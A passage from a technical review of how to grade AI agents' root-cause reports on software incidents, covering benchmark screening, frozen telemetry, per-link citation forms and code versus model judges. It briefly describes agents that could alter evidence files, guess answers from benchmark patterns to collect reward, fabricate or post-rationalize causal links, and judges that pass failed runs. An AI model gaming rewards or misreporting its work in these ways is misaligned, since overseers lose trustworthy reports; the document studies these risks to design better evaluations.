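Cai and colleagues describe injections that trigger an alert but leave too little evidence for even an expert to reconstruct the full causal chain. RCABench deliberately includes faults in databases that nobody monitors. If the shop recorded nothing about its database, the alert would still fire, but a grader would find no direct evidence for the middle of the path and might fail an agent that had inferred those links correctly. An experimenter should check the evidence for each reference link separately and mark links that the telemetry cannot confirm.

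Existing collections need the same screening. Bi and colleagues examined 542 cases from eight public datasets and kept 348. In 69 cases, the healthy period was not clean or there was another fault nearby. There was no evidence of the fault in 56 cases, and 38 had incomplete data. Some cases had more than one problem.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) presents an audit that checks whether an agent could have reached the labelled cause from the evidence, and applies it to 70 cases from one deployment of an online shop in the original OpenRCA benchmark. A second agent receives the correct answer, the first agent's reasoning and the telemetry, and tries to build a chain of evidence to the answer. The audit records a reasoning gap if the second agent succeeds where the first failed, and ambiguous data if it finds no supporting signal.

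The labelled component had abnormal metric values in 69 of the 70 cases, and in 65 of those, some fell within a minute of the labelled start. This suggests that missing data was seldom the main obstacle. But other components may look just as abnormal, so an abnormal value is not enough to identify the right one. Gopal and Krishnan also note that an agent that already knows the answer can build a chain that nobody would have found without it. The audit therefore gives only a minimum for the amount of ambiguous data.

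Two engineers checked a sample of 30 judgements. One agreed with the audit at a kappa of 0.70 and the other at 0.92, while their agreement with each other was 0.63. They also knew the correct answers, so their agreement does not remove this bias. A team could supplement the audit by giving the telemetry to several strong investigators without the label. If they all reach the same answer and it differs from the label, the incident should be reviewed again.

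The audit covers only root causes, but the same idea works for a single link in a path. We can test a link by asking whether the telemetry would have looked different if the link were false. The shop's failed checkout spans pass this test, because a request delayed by garbage collection would not have spent five seconds waiting for a database connection.

Gopal and Krishnan also measured the time between the benchmark's fault injections. Each case covers 30 minutes, but the median gap was only 26.6 minutes and the shortest was 3.1. In 26 of the 70 cases, a second labelled fault fell in the same window. Effects of an earlier fault can therefore appear at the start of a window and look like the beginning of the incident. In the benchmark's other deployment of the shop, an agent that preferred the earliest abnormality put 53% of its estimated start times at the edge of the window, where no injection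 could have occurred. Without that preference, the share fell to 15%. Effects left over from earlier faults are a plausible explanation, but Gopal and Krishnan did not test it directly.

### Freezing the telemetry and hiding the answer

Once the incident is over and late data has arrived, the experimenter should export the telemetry to a fixed copy. Monitoring systems often delete old records or replace detailed measurements with averages. If a report cites the state of the shop's connection pool at 14:03:30, a grader might find a clear reading in the week of the incident, but three months later find only an hourly average that is too coarse to check the citation. With a fixed copy, the agent and the grader get the same result from the same query.

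The agent must also be unable to write to that copy. Many agents write and run their own code, so they could alter a file by accident or on purpose. An agent connected to the live system could also create new telemetry by restarting a service or sending test requests. In their experiments, Bi and colleagues instructed the coding agent Codex to read only the case folder, leave the data unchanged and stay off the network. Such instructions are useful, but file permissions and a blocked network connection enforce them. A simple arrangement is to give the agent a disposable copy or a read-only account, while the grader uses an original that the agent cannot reach. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, lets anyone confirm later that the original is intact.

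The injection tool can leave records in the telemetry that let an agent name the root cause without investigating. In the shop, these might include a process named after the stress tool or a Kubernetes event recording the experiment. Bi and colleagues remove the tools' components, spans, log lines and events from their cases. The "OOMKilled" record is also a consequence of the experiment, but it has to stay because it is real evidence for the first link. After the cleaning, the experimenter should check every reference link again, in case the deletion removed its evidence.

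File names can leak the answer too. An example case in *ops-lite* has "ts-order-service-exception" in its name, which identifies the faulty service and the type of fault. OperationsPAI's *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* (2026) puts the fault type in the folder name. Both collections also store the injection record and the causal graph in the same folder as the telemetry, so anyone who gives such a folder to an agent must first rename it and remove the answers. Cai and colleagues avoid the problem in RCA100 by distributing the answers as a separate package.

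Patterns that repeat across incidents are harder to remove. Bi and colleagues note that the public collection RCAEval injects faults into only five services per application. An agent that learned this could guess the faulty service correctly one time in five without reading any telemetry. The risk is greatest in training, where an agent sees many incidents from the same source and earns a reward for every correct guess.

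### Missing traces, inaccurate clocks and disputed paths

Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. Suppose 18% of 600 checkout requests fail during the outage, for a total of 108 failures. If the shop keeps a random 1% of traces, there is about a 34% chance (0.99^108) that it keeps none from those failures. It would then lose the best evidence that the full pool caused the timeouts. Some systems keep only traces of slow or failed requests, but this removes the healthy ones needed for comparison. A test system should keep every trace from both periods if storage allows. Otherwise, the record should state the sampling rule so that a grader does not treat a missing trace as proof that nothing happened.

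Clock errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose the shop's pool is full at 14:03:30 and a checkout times out at 14:03:41. If the clock on the machine that records the pool is 20 seconds fast, the reading is stamped 14:03:50, and the pool seems to fill after the timeout. A grader that requires causes to come before effects would reject this true link. The experimenter should synchronise the clocks, measure any remaining difference and store it with the incident. The grader can then treat the order as undecided when two events are closer together than the possible error.

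Infrequent measurements cause similar uncertainty. In the cases Gopal and Krishnan audited, the system recorded metrics once a minute and no injection coincided with a measurement, so even a perfect agent couldn't have read the exact start time from them. Time zones can cause much larger errors. Bi and colleagues converted all their cases to UTC and had to adapt one published agent that used times eight hours ahead. Without such a correction, a query can return an empty result that looks like a lack of evidence. RCABench includes faults that deliberately shift a service's clock, and almost every diagnostic method that Fang and colleagues tested failed completely on them.

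An incident may also have more than one valid path. Lu and colleagues combine all the paths from the root cause to the symptom in a single graph, and the sample case in *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1* lists three path outlines for one processor fault. True accounts can differ in detail too, as when an agent writes that the cache restart overloaded the database but doesn't mention the catalogue reads in between. If the reference names events and not just services, a grader can recognise this as a shortened version of two true links. The reference should also include side effects, such as slow catalogue pages, and mark them as true but not part of the path to failed checkouts.

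Some reference paths will still be wrong or unusable. In two of RCA100's 103 cases, the labelled root cause does not match any component in the accompanying system map. Lu and colleagues reused only the 57 cases in which the path between services had at least one link and the telemetry supported every link. The other 46 were unsuitable for testing links between services, but they are not necessarily mistakes, since a fault may stay within one service. Gopal and Krishnan found a smaller mismatch in the original OpenRCA, where a label reads "frontend" while the telemetry uses names such as "frontend-0". A grader that compares names literally would not match the two.

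A wrong reference does the most damage when a grader treats it as final. If an agent cites convincing telemetry for a link that the reference lacks, the grader should send the link to a person for review instead of failing it automatically. That person needs to see the evidence behind the reference, so the experimenter should store the evidence with every link. The reference also needs a new version number whenever it is corrected. *OpenRCA2 v1* regenerated its causal graphs for its May 2026 release, and the same agent report could earn a different score against an older set.

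## Requiring a citation for every link and checking it

A free-form report is hard to check, even with frozen telemetry and a good reference path, because one sentence can contain several claims. For example, "These pauses slowed checkout until requests timed out" contains three claims: long pauses occurred, requests timed out, and the pauses caused the timeouts. A grader needs evidence for all three, so the agent should fill in a fixed form for every causal link.

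### What the agent writes for each link

For the link in which the shop's full connection pool makes checkout time out, the form might look like this:

```
cause       all 50 connections in pool "shop-db" in use, from 14:03:30
effect      checkout requests time out, from 14:03:41
mechanism   a checkout needs a connection, waits 5 s for one, then gives up
status      stated as fact

cause query        highest db_pool_in_use for "shop-db", 14:02:00 to 14:05:00
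  result           50
effect query       count of "no database connection" in the checkout log,
                   14:02:00 to 14:10:00
  result           108
connection query   failed checkouts that spent 5 s waiting for "shop-db",
                   14:02:00 to 14:10:00
  result           108 of 108
```

The cause and the effect are events, each with a component, an observable change and a time. The mechanism explains how the cause could produce the effect, which makes the link testable. If checkouts time out after waiting five seconds for a connection, their spans should contain a wait of that length. The status field lets the agent mark a link as an inference, because a labeled guess is not a fabricated link.

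The connection query is usually the hardest to supply, and existing report formats often leave it out. *PRAXIS* (2025), an agent that combines program code with telemetry, gives a propagation chain and supports its diagnosis of each component with evidence from both. Such evidence can show that the cache, the catalogue and checkout all misbehaved, but not which affected which.

*C-RE-ACT* (Salvat Lozano, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with an agent that diagnoses faults in mobile networks. The agent's reports include an ordered chain of metric changes that leads to the suspected component. Every element must rest on an observation or on a link in a causal graph, but the system infers that graph from the same metrics. A grader should not accept such a graph as evidence for a link, because the graph is also a product of the diagnosis.

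Asking for evidence changes how agents work. Lu and colleagues tested DiagGuard, which gives the agent an overview of the available data, a checklist before it starts and a review before it answers. With DiagGuard, 44.7% of runs contained untested links, down from 57.3%. Confusion between the calling and the called service did not fall significantly and still affected 13.6% of runs. A citation requirement may similarly reduce untested links but leave misreadings for the grader to catch.

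### How finely to split the account

A link that skips intermediate steps can hide a false mechanism. In the shop example, "The cache restart made checkout requests time out" is true, and telemetry confirms both events. An agent that wrongly believes the restart caused the timeouts through garbage-collection pauses could still write this sentence and pass, because it never has to mention the pauses.

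A workable rule is to start a new link whenever the failure reaches another component or a shared resource, or when the mechanism changes. This rule produces the five links in the shop's reference path. The agent should stop splitting where the telemetry records nothing in between. For example, a checkout request joins a queue for a connection, a timer starts, and the request times out, but the shop records all of this as a single span. Separate links for these steps would have no separate evidence, and an agent could use them to pad its report.

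Each event must also make sense on its own. In an incident report, "It slowed down" does not identify what slowed down, so a reader cannot tell which claim the citation is meant to support. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. In one of its examples, the citation follows the single word "novel", and the reader cannot tell which claim it is meant to support.

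Some effects need two causes. Slack's cache restarts did no visible harm until they coincided with peak traffic, so a correct account must list both as joint causes of the overload. If the report form allows only one cause per link, the agent has to either leave one out or present each as sufficient by itself.

### Why a query is better evidence than a quoted line

A quoted log line is easy to read and a grader can search for it, but it doesn't show how often the message appears or whether it also appears on a normal day. For example, the inventory service's refusal message also appeared before the incident, though far less often, and a single quoted message would look the same from either period.

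A query with a time window lets the grader repeat the search, count the results and run the same search on the healthy period. The grader can also widen the window or check a neighbouring service, which often exposes selective evidence. A quotation alongside the query still helps when the exact wording matters, as with "OOMKilled".

Researchers who cite changing databases have similar needs. The Research Data Alliance (RDA, 2025), an organisation that promotes data sharing, recommends storing the query with its timestamp and a checksum of the result, so that a later reader can rerun the query and confirm that the result is the same. It also recommends a fixed sort order, because otherwise a query for "the first 20 errors" could return a different 20 each time, and a correct citation would appear to fail. If the data can change, RDA's full recommendations also require the system to keep earlier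 versions. The frozen copy of the shop's telemetry meets that requirement. A matching checksum proves only that the result is unchanged, so the grader still has to judge what the result means.

### Evidence that exists, that the agent inspected, and that supports the link

These three properties are easy to confuse because a good citation has all of them. An agent that invents a log line cites evidence that does not exist. Another agent might guess from experience that the pool was full and cite the pool metric, which supports the claim, without querying it. The agent that blames garbage collection might open a chart of slow catalogue responses and cite it correctly, but the chart does not show garbage-collection pauses.

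A grader needs only the report and the telemetry to check whether the evidence exists and supports the link, but also needs a log of the agent's queries and their results to check whether the agent inspected that evidence. Kwok and colleagues use such a log for data pipelines and count a correct diagnosis as grounded if the agent opened at least half of the reference evidence. They warn that this measures how much of the evidence the agent opened, not whether the diagnosis depended on it.

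Even a citation with all three properties does not prove that the agent reasoned from the evidence. The agent may have settled on an answer first and then looked for a matching record, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They call a citation "faithful" only if the source supports the statement and also influenced it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured the problem with a small language model that answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. They copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked again. Although the passage that supported the answer was still there, the model switched its citation to the altered passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Three versions that other researchers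 had trained to find correct answers switched citations about as often.

The rates come from short factual questions and a model with 7 billion parameters, so they may not apply to incident reports. But an experimenter could adapt the method by changing the pool readings in the agent's copy of the telemetry from 50 to 22 and checking whether the agent still blames a full pool.

How much this matters depends on what the grade is for. An engineer who has to repair the shop needs a true account and can use one even if the agent reached it by luck. A team choosing or training an agent has more reason to care whether the agent inspected the evidence, because a lucky guess in one incident will not help the agent with the next.

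### Confirming the two events

The grader should first check that the cited record exists and contains what the agent claims, because this check takes the least work. It runs each query again and compares the result with the reported one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader called Sauron that checks agents' records of their own tasks this way. Every claim comes with a type of evidence and a location, and Sauron fetches the content from the original source. A program compares exact values. A language model judges claims that need interpretation, and it receives only the claim and the cited content so that the reasoning behind the claim cannot influence it. If Sauron cannot retrieve the source, it rejects the claim and gives the reason.

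For the shop, a program could confirm that the pool query returns 50, but deciding that a chart of slow responses is not a chart of garbage-collection pauses takes interpretation. Salvat Lozano and colleagues used a script to check the reports on 280 incidents. Although the agent was built to cite its evidence, only 64% of its reports passed every check, while 81% passed all the checks on cited metrics.

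If the record is accurate, the grader checks whether it differs from the healthy period by running the same query on the ten minutes before the incident. In the shop, the pool never had more than 22 connections in use during that time, so 50 is a change. This test rules out conditions that were already present, such as a service that always logs a few errors.

The difference should also exceed normal variation, and a grader must be careful when the agent had many metrics to choose from. If a test wrongly flags 1% of unchanged metrics, an agent that searches 5,000 of them will find about 50 false alarms and could cite any of them to support a plausible explanation. The grader can guard against this by requiring the change to appear in a second source, such as the logs.

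Whether a grader can run the healthy-period test reliably depends on the dataset. As Gopal and Krishnan note, the original OpenRCA benchmark provides neither a verified clean period nor the time of the injection, so a grader would have to estimate both. Even with clean data, passing the test shows only that an event belongs to the incident, so a side effect such as the slow catalogue pages would also pass.

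### Order, route and rival causes

A cause has to begin before its effect. To allow for errors, the grader should compare the latest time the cause could have begun with the earliest time the effect could have. The shop records its pool metric every 30 seconds. The metric was 31 at 14:03:00 and 50 at 14:03:30, so the pool filled between those readings. The first checkout to time out started waiting at 14:03:36. Even if each clock is off by up to 0.2 seconds, the pool filled more than five seconds before that checkout started waiting.

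With only one reading a minute, the pool would first appear full at 14:04:00, and it would be unclear which event came first. An effect that clearly precedes its supposed cause contradicts the link, but the correct order is only weak evidence for it, because in a spreading failure almost every early problem precedes almost every later one, whether or not it caused it.

The grader then looks for a route by which the effect could travel, such as a call between two services, a resource that both use, or an identifier that appears in both records. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) requires a shared identifier for any causal link. The identifier for the first link of the shop's path is the name of the cache container, which appears in both the injection record and the restart record. The identifier for the link between the full pool and checkout is the name of the pool.

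A map of the system shows only possible routes, but a trace can show that a particular request took one. If the trace of a failed checkout includes a five-second wait for the pool, it records the cause and the effect in the same request. The cause must also be large enough to explain the effect, which by itself rules out the catalogue's 15-millisecond pauses.

Several causes may fit the same observations, so the grader should list other mechanisms that could produce the effect and find a measurement that would distinguish each one from the reported cause. For the failed checkouts, the alternatives include a slow payment provider and a shortage of processor time in checkout. Either would lengthen other spans and leave the wait for a connection short. The grader can also compare similar components. If every service that uses the database slows down at the same moment, slowness in one of them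 is weak evidence that this service is the cause.

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic agent that explicitly compares rival hypotheses. It divides each hypothesis into claims, collects verdicts for and against each claim, and ranks the hypotheses by the difference, keeping plausible alternatives on the list. On 66 real incidents, adding this procedure raised the average score a language-model judge gave the agent's process from 44.0 to 50.5. The score for its final answers rose from 51.0 to 57.7. The agent completed 62 cases instead of 65, partly because it sometimes declined to settle on an answer. Although the study tested an agent, the procedure also suits a grader.

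No list of rival explanations is ever complete, so a link isn't proven just because it holds up better than the rivals listed. Failing the comparison is more informative, because if two mechanisms predict the same telemetry, the grader has no basis for accepting either.

### Running the incident again without the suspected cause

So far every test has relied on observation. Observation can show that checkouts fail when the pool is full, but a third event might produce both. An intervention changes the suspected cause deliberately and leaves the rest of the system alone. Statisticians write the difference as

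```
P(timeout | pool not full)        timeouts when the pool happens to have room
P(timeout | do(pool not full))    timeouts when someone keeps room in the pool
```

The first quantity can be low just because quiet periods have neither full pools nor timeouts. The causal question is about the second. *ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates studies of existing data, likewise lets descriptive analyses support claims of association but blocks causal claims unless the study has the necessary design and validation.

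In a test system, the experimenter can inject the same fault again with one link disabled. For the shop, the experimenter could reserve ten of the 50 connections for checkout. Suppose they repeat the memory stress five times with this change and five times without it. In both sets, the cache restarts and the database load rises to about 1,900 queries a second, but the share of checkouts that fail drops from about 18% without the change to 0.3% with it. Since the rest of the incident still happened, this drop is strong evidence that checkouts failed because they could not get a connection.

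Repeating the incident without the memory stress would be much less useful, because all the symptoms would disappear, as both the true account and the false one predict. The injection record already establishes the root cause, and only an intervention in the middle of the path can distinguish between two accounts of what followed.

Repeats also have limits. Timing and traffic vary, so a single run may mislead. The change can have side effects, for example if it requires restarting a service. When two causes are each sufficient, removing one leaves the effect in place even though both were active. A repeat is also a new incident that shows what a full pool does under these conditions, so the original traces are still needed to show that the same thing happened the first time.

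An experimenter can automate the procedure with existing tools. *MicroRemed* (2025), a benchmark for automatic repairs, starts a real microservice system, injects a fault, runs a language model's proposed repair, checks whether the fault is gone and restores the system. However, a successful repair is weaker evidence than a controlled repeat, because restarting checkout might clear its waiting requests regardless of what delayed them. Datasets that contain only stored telemetry, such as OpenRCA, do not allow repeats.

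### Claims of absence and missing data

Agents often rule out a component by reporting that nothing was wrong with it. A claim such as "There were no errors in the database" is based on an empty search result, but a search can come back empty even when there were errors. The agent may have used the wrong service name, time zone or message format. The database may have stopped logging, or the search tool may have cut off its output.

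Sauron, by Sanayei and colleagues, therefore limits a claim of absence to what the check covered. It may conclude that an agent never used a certain tool only after searching all recorded tool calls. An exploratory search without matches or a shortened view of a file does not count as proof. Flynt similarly requires a search of every place where the missing item should have been.

In the shop example, the grader would first confirm that the database was logging. Suppose it wrote about 4,000 routine messages in the ten minutes before the incident and a similar number during it, none of them errors. The report would then be right that there were no database errors, but that wouldn't rule out the database as a cause. Checkout requests were waiting inside their own service for a free connection and never reached the database, so it logged no errors for them. The grader therefore also has to check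 whether the suspected problem would have produced the missing message.

Monitoring tools can make a service look healthy when data is missing. CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, has a setting that treats missing data points as "good" when it evaluates an alarm. According to AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation*, this suits counters that report only when an error occurs. The guide recommends the opposite setting for a heartbeat, the regular signal that shows a service is running, because missing data there means trouble. By default, an alarm with too little data goes into a separate state, "INSUFFICIENT_DATA".

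A grader needs the same knowledge about every metric it reads. It should also check the volume of activity, because a service that receives no requests has no failed requests, and its error chart stays at zero while customers see an outage. If the agent cites that chart as a sign of health, the grader should check how many requests the service handled.

### Three verdicts

After the tests, the grader gives each link one of three verdicts. A link is supported if both events occurred as described, both differ from the healthy period, their order is possible, the telemetry shows a path the effect took in this incident, and no rival explanation fits equally well. It is contradicted if the telemetry contains something the link rules out or lacks something the link requires. Otherwise, the verdict is "cannot be determined".

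Without the third verdict, the grader would have to choose between true and false, and would reject correct links through unmonitored components or accept plausible ones without evidence. *OOM-RL II* (2026) makes the same distinction in a study of financial losses that coincided with changes to the software. It lists the claim that a software change caused the loss as "not established", which does not mean false. To establish it, the study would need a defined intervention and a comparison.

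If Sauron cannot verify a requirement, it marks the requirement as unmet and notes that evidence was missing. That is reasonable for deciding whether an agent has earned credit, but it gives false claims and untestable ones the same verdict. A link grader needs something closer to the verdicts in *JustDiag!*, which are "supports", "contradicts" and "insufficient".

The grader should give a reason for every verdict. A link may be undetermined because the agent cited nothing, because it cited the wrong record, or because nobody recorded the relevant data. The agent is responsible in the first two cases and the experimenter in the last. For a supported link, the grader should also note the strongest test it passed, since a link that held when the incident was repeated is more certain than one supported only by matching charts.

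### Checking two links from the shop

Checkout requests time out at 14:03:41 in both the true account and the false one. The cause is the full connection pool in the true account and garbage-collection pauses in the catalogue service in the false one. The agent that blames the pauses cites a query for slow catalogue responses. All the results below are invented.

| Test | Full pool makes checkout time out | Garbage-collection pauses make checkout time out |
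|---|---|---|
| Cited records | Pool at 50 of 50; 108 timeouts in the log | Catalogue responses take 3.8 s, but the query contains no pauses |
| Healthy period | At most 22 connections in use; no such timeouts | Longest pause about 15 ms in both periods |
| Order | Pool full by 14:03:30; first wait begins at 14:03:36 | No long pause to compare |
| Route | All 108 failed requests waited 5 s for this pool | Checkout calls the catalogue only once it has a connection; no failed request got that far |
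| Rival causes | Payment provider and processor load normal | The wait for the pool accounts for the whole delay |
| Repeat without the cause | With ten connections reserved, failures drop from 18% to 0.3% | With a garbage collector that hardly pauses, failures stay at 18% |
| Verdict | Supported | Contradicted |

The agent's citation for the pauses leads to real data, the data differ sharply from the healthy period, and the catalogue slowed down before the first checkout failed. A grader that mistook slow responses for pauses would therefore pass the link on these three checks. A system map would also show a call between checkout and the catalogue. At that stage, the mistake shows up only when the grader queries pause lengths directly.

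If the catalogue had recorded no garbage-collection data, the checkout spans would still contradict the agent's account, because no failed request waited for the catalogue. But the agent could revise the account to say that the catalogue froze while holding database connections and so filled the connection pool. This version fits the spans, so the grader would need to compare it with the database load to reject it. The load rose from 200 to 1,900 queries a second, but a frozen service sends fewer queries.

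The true link can also lose its support. If the shop kept neither traces nor the checkout log, the grader would have only two charts, one showing the pool filling and one showing failures rising. Both changes would stand out from the healthy period and occur in the right order, but nothing would connect the failed requests to the pool. The correct verdict on this true link would then be "cannot be determined", unless the experimenter could repeat the incident.

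## Fixed code, a text-only judge or a judge with tools

The tests used to judge a causal link require different abilities. A program can run a query and compare two timestamps, but deciding whether garbage-collection pauses could explain a five-second wait takes some understanding of the software. A grader can assign each test to fixed code (rules written before grading began), a text-only judge, or a judge with tools.

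Several experiments compare these checkers, but none tests them on grading incident reports against telemetry. In the nearest study, by Riddell and colleagues, GPT-5 labelled reasoning failures in root-cause analyses, but the study did not compare GPT-5 with another kind of checker. The other experiments cover office work, database changes, questions about company records, and plans for calling software tools. Their scores will not carry over to incident reports. The kinds of mistakes each checker made are a better guide, especially where the task resembles querying telemetry.

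### Dividing the tests between code and a model

Riddell and colleagues used a model as judge because the agents' records were too long and unstructured for a program to parse. A fixed form for each causal link removes much of this obstacle, since it puts the times, queries and results in known places. Code can then handle most of the factual tests:

| Test | Checker | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cited record exists and has the reported value | Code | Names that differ slightly, such as "frontend" and "frontend-0" |
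| The value differs from the healthy period | Code | A badly chosen threshold |
| The cause begins before the effect | Code | Clock errors that nobody recorded |
| Both records carry the same identifier | Code | Two effects of one cause also share an identifier |
| The record shows the event the agent described | Model, given the record | Slow responses mistaken for pauses |
| The mechanism could produce this effect | Model, given the records | A plausible mechanism accepted without evidence |
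| No rival cause fits equally well | Model with tools | A search that stops too early |

Code gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read the rule behind it. But a mistake in the rule affects every report, and code handles free text poorly. One agent might write that the shop's pool "ran dry", another that "no connections were left" and a third that checkout suffered "connection starvation". A program that searches for "pool full" would miss all three, but a language model would easily match them to a reading of 50 out of 50.

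### How much tools improve a judge

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of tool access. It covers 516 recorded agent runs on 155 tasks, including web searches, changes to files and Postgres databases, and edits to office documents. The judge had to decide whether the agent had succeeded. A text-only version saw only the record of the run. For the file, database and document tasks, the researchers also replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, which a second version of the judge could inspect with tools.

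The table shows F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 falls when the judge passes a failed run or fails a successful one.

| Tasks | Runs | GPT-5 mini, text only | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, text only | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
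| Postgres databases | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average of the seven groups | | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised the average by about 13 points for each model. That average weights all seven groups equally, so the office-document groups make up three sevenths of it but only a fifth of the runs. In the other four groups, GPT-5 mini gained about 5 points on average and DeepSeek about 12.

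The Postgres tasks come closest to checking telemetry, because the judge has to write queries and interpret the rows they return. Both models gain the least from tools on these tasks. DeepSeek gains 6.4 points and GPT-5 mini gains 1.8, which is within the variation between its repeated runs. The gains may be small because the record of a database task already contains many query results, so even the text-only judge has much of the evidence. A text-only judge grading an incident report sees only the report, so tools could help more there.

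A judge can have a high F1 score and still pass many failed runs, which is the error that matters most to someone looking for fabricated links. On the Postgres tasks, GPT-5 mini with tools passed 35% of the failed runs and DeepSeek passed 57%, compared with 46% and 70% without tools. DeepSeek had the higher F1 score because it rejected few successful runs. On deep web search, tools raised DeepSeek's F1 by 19 points, but its false acceptance rate also rose, from 21% to 36%.

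Most of the remaining errors came after the judge had retrieved its evidence. On Postgres, DeepSeek misread what a tool returned in about 49% of its errors, and in about 42% it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Only about 9% came from failing to call a tool or choosing the wrong one. In one file task, the agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge compared all the files, found seven pairs with one copy still in the old folder, and worked out the correct rule, but it still passed the run because it found the agent's interpretation "defensible". A judge checking the shop's false report could similarly look up the 15-millisecond pauses and still accept them as the cause of a five-second delay.

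Allowing the judge more rounds of tool use raised F1 in every group where Shi and colleagues tested this, and the gains were largest when the limit was low. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, while DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its reasoning mode and 77.1 with it. A team that has to choose should probably allow more rounds of tool use before it increases reasoning.

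Tools can also make a judge worse. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on the file tasks when it received tools. In a different agent framework, GPT-5 mini did worse on broad web search with tools than without them. A stronger model can make up for missing tools on some tasks. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 from text alone, which beats GPT-5 mini with tools but not DeepSeek with tools. All these models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher in every column.

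### Why other comparisons favour tools less

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for judges that carry out explicit checks, most of them with tools. It compared five such judges with three reasoning models trained to grade from text. The judges had to choose the better of two fixed answers on three benchmarks.

TIR-Judge, which researchers had trained to run code while judging, was the best of the five. It scored 83.7% on the benchmark RM-Bench, compared with 70.4–73.9% for the three text-only models and 50.2–66.9% for the other four judges. On JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored 66.7%, level with the text-only models, while the other four scored 44.8–51.9%, about as well as guessing.

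This comparison does not isolate the effect of tools, because the judges use different models and training. You and colleagues also note that it only partly tests the search for missing evidence, since a judge can often choose between two finished answers from their text. In the January 2026 version of the survey, they distinguish tools that collect evidence from tools that check correctness, such as theorem provers. A link grader mainly needs tools that collect evidence, which benchmarks of fixed answers test least. The survey is therefore weak evidence against giving an incident judge access to telemetry, but it does show that tools and extra steps alone do not make a judge accurate.

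### The evidence for fixed code

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, compared fixed code with a model judge on desktop tasks. For each of 33 applications, they wrote code that reads the application's internal state, such as the cells of a spreadsheet or the bookmarks in a browser. They also had people grade 120 completed tasks. The code agreed with the human verdict on 113 of them, and the model judge agreed on 95. The gap was smaller on individual requirements, 97.3% against 92.2%, but one misjudged requirement can change the verdict on a whole task, just as one misjudged link can change the verdict on a causal path.

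The two checkers had different evidence. The judge read the agent's actions and selected screenshots, and could request more, but it could not query the application. If an agent typed two words into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot could look almost right, while the code read the exact contents. The result therefore reflects the judge's limited access as much as its judgement. This is a reason to give a model that grades causal links the reading "50 of 50 connections" rather than a picture of a chart.

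The choice of tasks also favoured code, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with requirements that a program could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. A program also cannot reliably check whether a mechanism could have caused a particular delay, but a link grader has to assess this.

Even suitable code checks needed debugging. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple trial tasks and graded the results with both code and a model judge. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of these. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76 within three attempts. On the 120 tasks that people had graded, the repairs raised the code's agreement with them from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge agreed with people on 79% of the tasks, less than even the unrepaired code.

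A team can use the same method on incident reports by checking causal links with both code and a model and investigating every disagreement. This won't reveal mistakes that both make, so a person also needs to check some of the links.

### GroundEval's contract and its rule for causal claims

Flynt's GroundEval goes further and removes the model from grading. It tests agents in a simulated company with chat messages, tickets, wiki pages and other records. GroundEval scores an agent's answers against a contract, a machine-readable description of what the agent must check, which evidence it may use, which time limits apply and what the answer should contain. Software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it. Code then scores the answer and the agent's search record separately.

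For a causal question, the contract names the types of the two events, the longest permitted gap between them, the identifier they must share and the acceptable names for the mechanism. Adapted to the shop, the causal part might look like this:

```
cause event         connection pool full
effect event        checkout timeout
longest gap         60 seconds
shared identifier   pool name
mechanism           "pool exhaustion" or "waiting for a connection"
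```

The shared identifier blocks claims based on timing alone, and it can also reveal a link that an agent missed. In one of Flynt's cases, an agent opened an incident ticket that listed a chat thread connecting the incident to a later message to an outside contact. The agent did not open the thread and concluded that the two events were unrelated because their topics differed, and GroundEval marked the answer down.

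But a shared identifier does not prove that one event caused the other. In the shop, the slow catalogue pages and the failed checkouts both involve the "shop-db" pool, yet neither caused the other. The rule should therefore reject unsupported links but not automatically accept those that pass.

Flynt also compares the code with two text-only judges on a single answer. Asked whether anyone had created a certain wiki page on a given day, the agent said no without ever opening the page, which did exist. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 out of 1 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the agent's search record 0.273. The judges had only the question and the agent's prose, so the case does not show how a judge with access to the wiki or the search record would have done.

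GroundEval has had little testing. Flynt is the only author, the records come from one simulated company, and one model answered all 96 questions. A contract drafted from a single run omits anything that run did not touch, unless the reviewer notices the omission. Part of the score depends on naming the mechanism in words from a fixed list, so a correct explanation in other words can lose marks.

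Fixed code makes a score repeatable, but someone still has to check that the score measures what it should. On the 27 causal questions, the model's average answer score was 0.22 without access to any records and 0.06 with access. Flynt attributes much of the 0.22 to clues in the wording of the questions.

### Letting code fetch the records and a model rule on them

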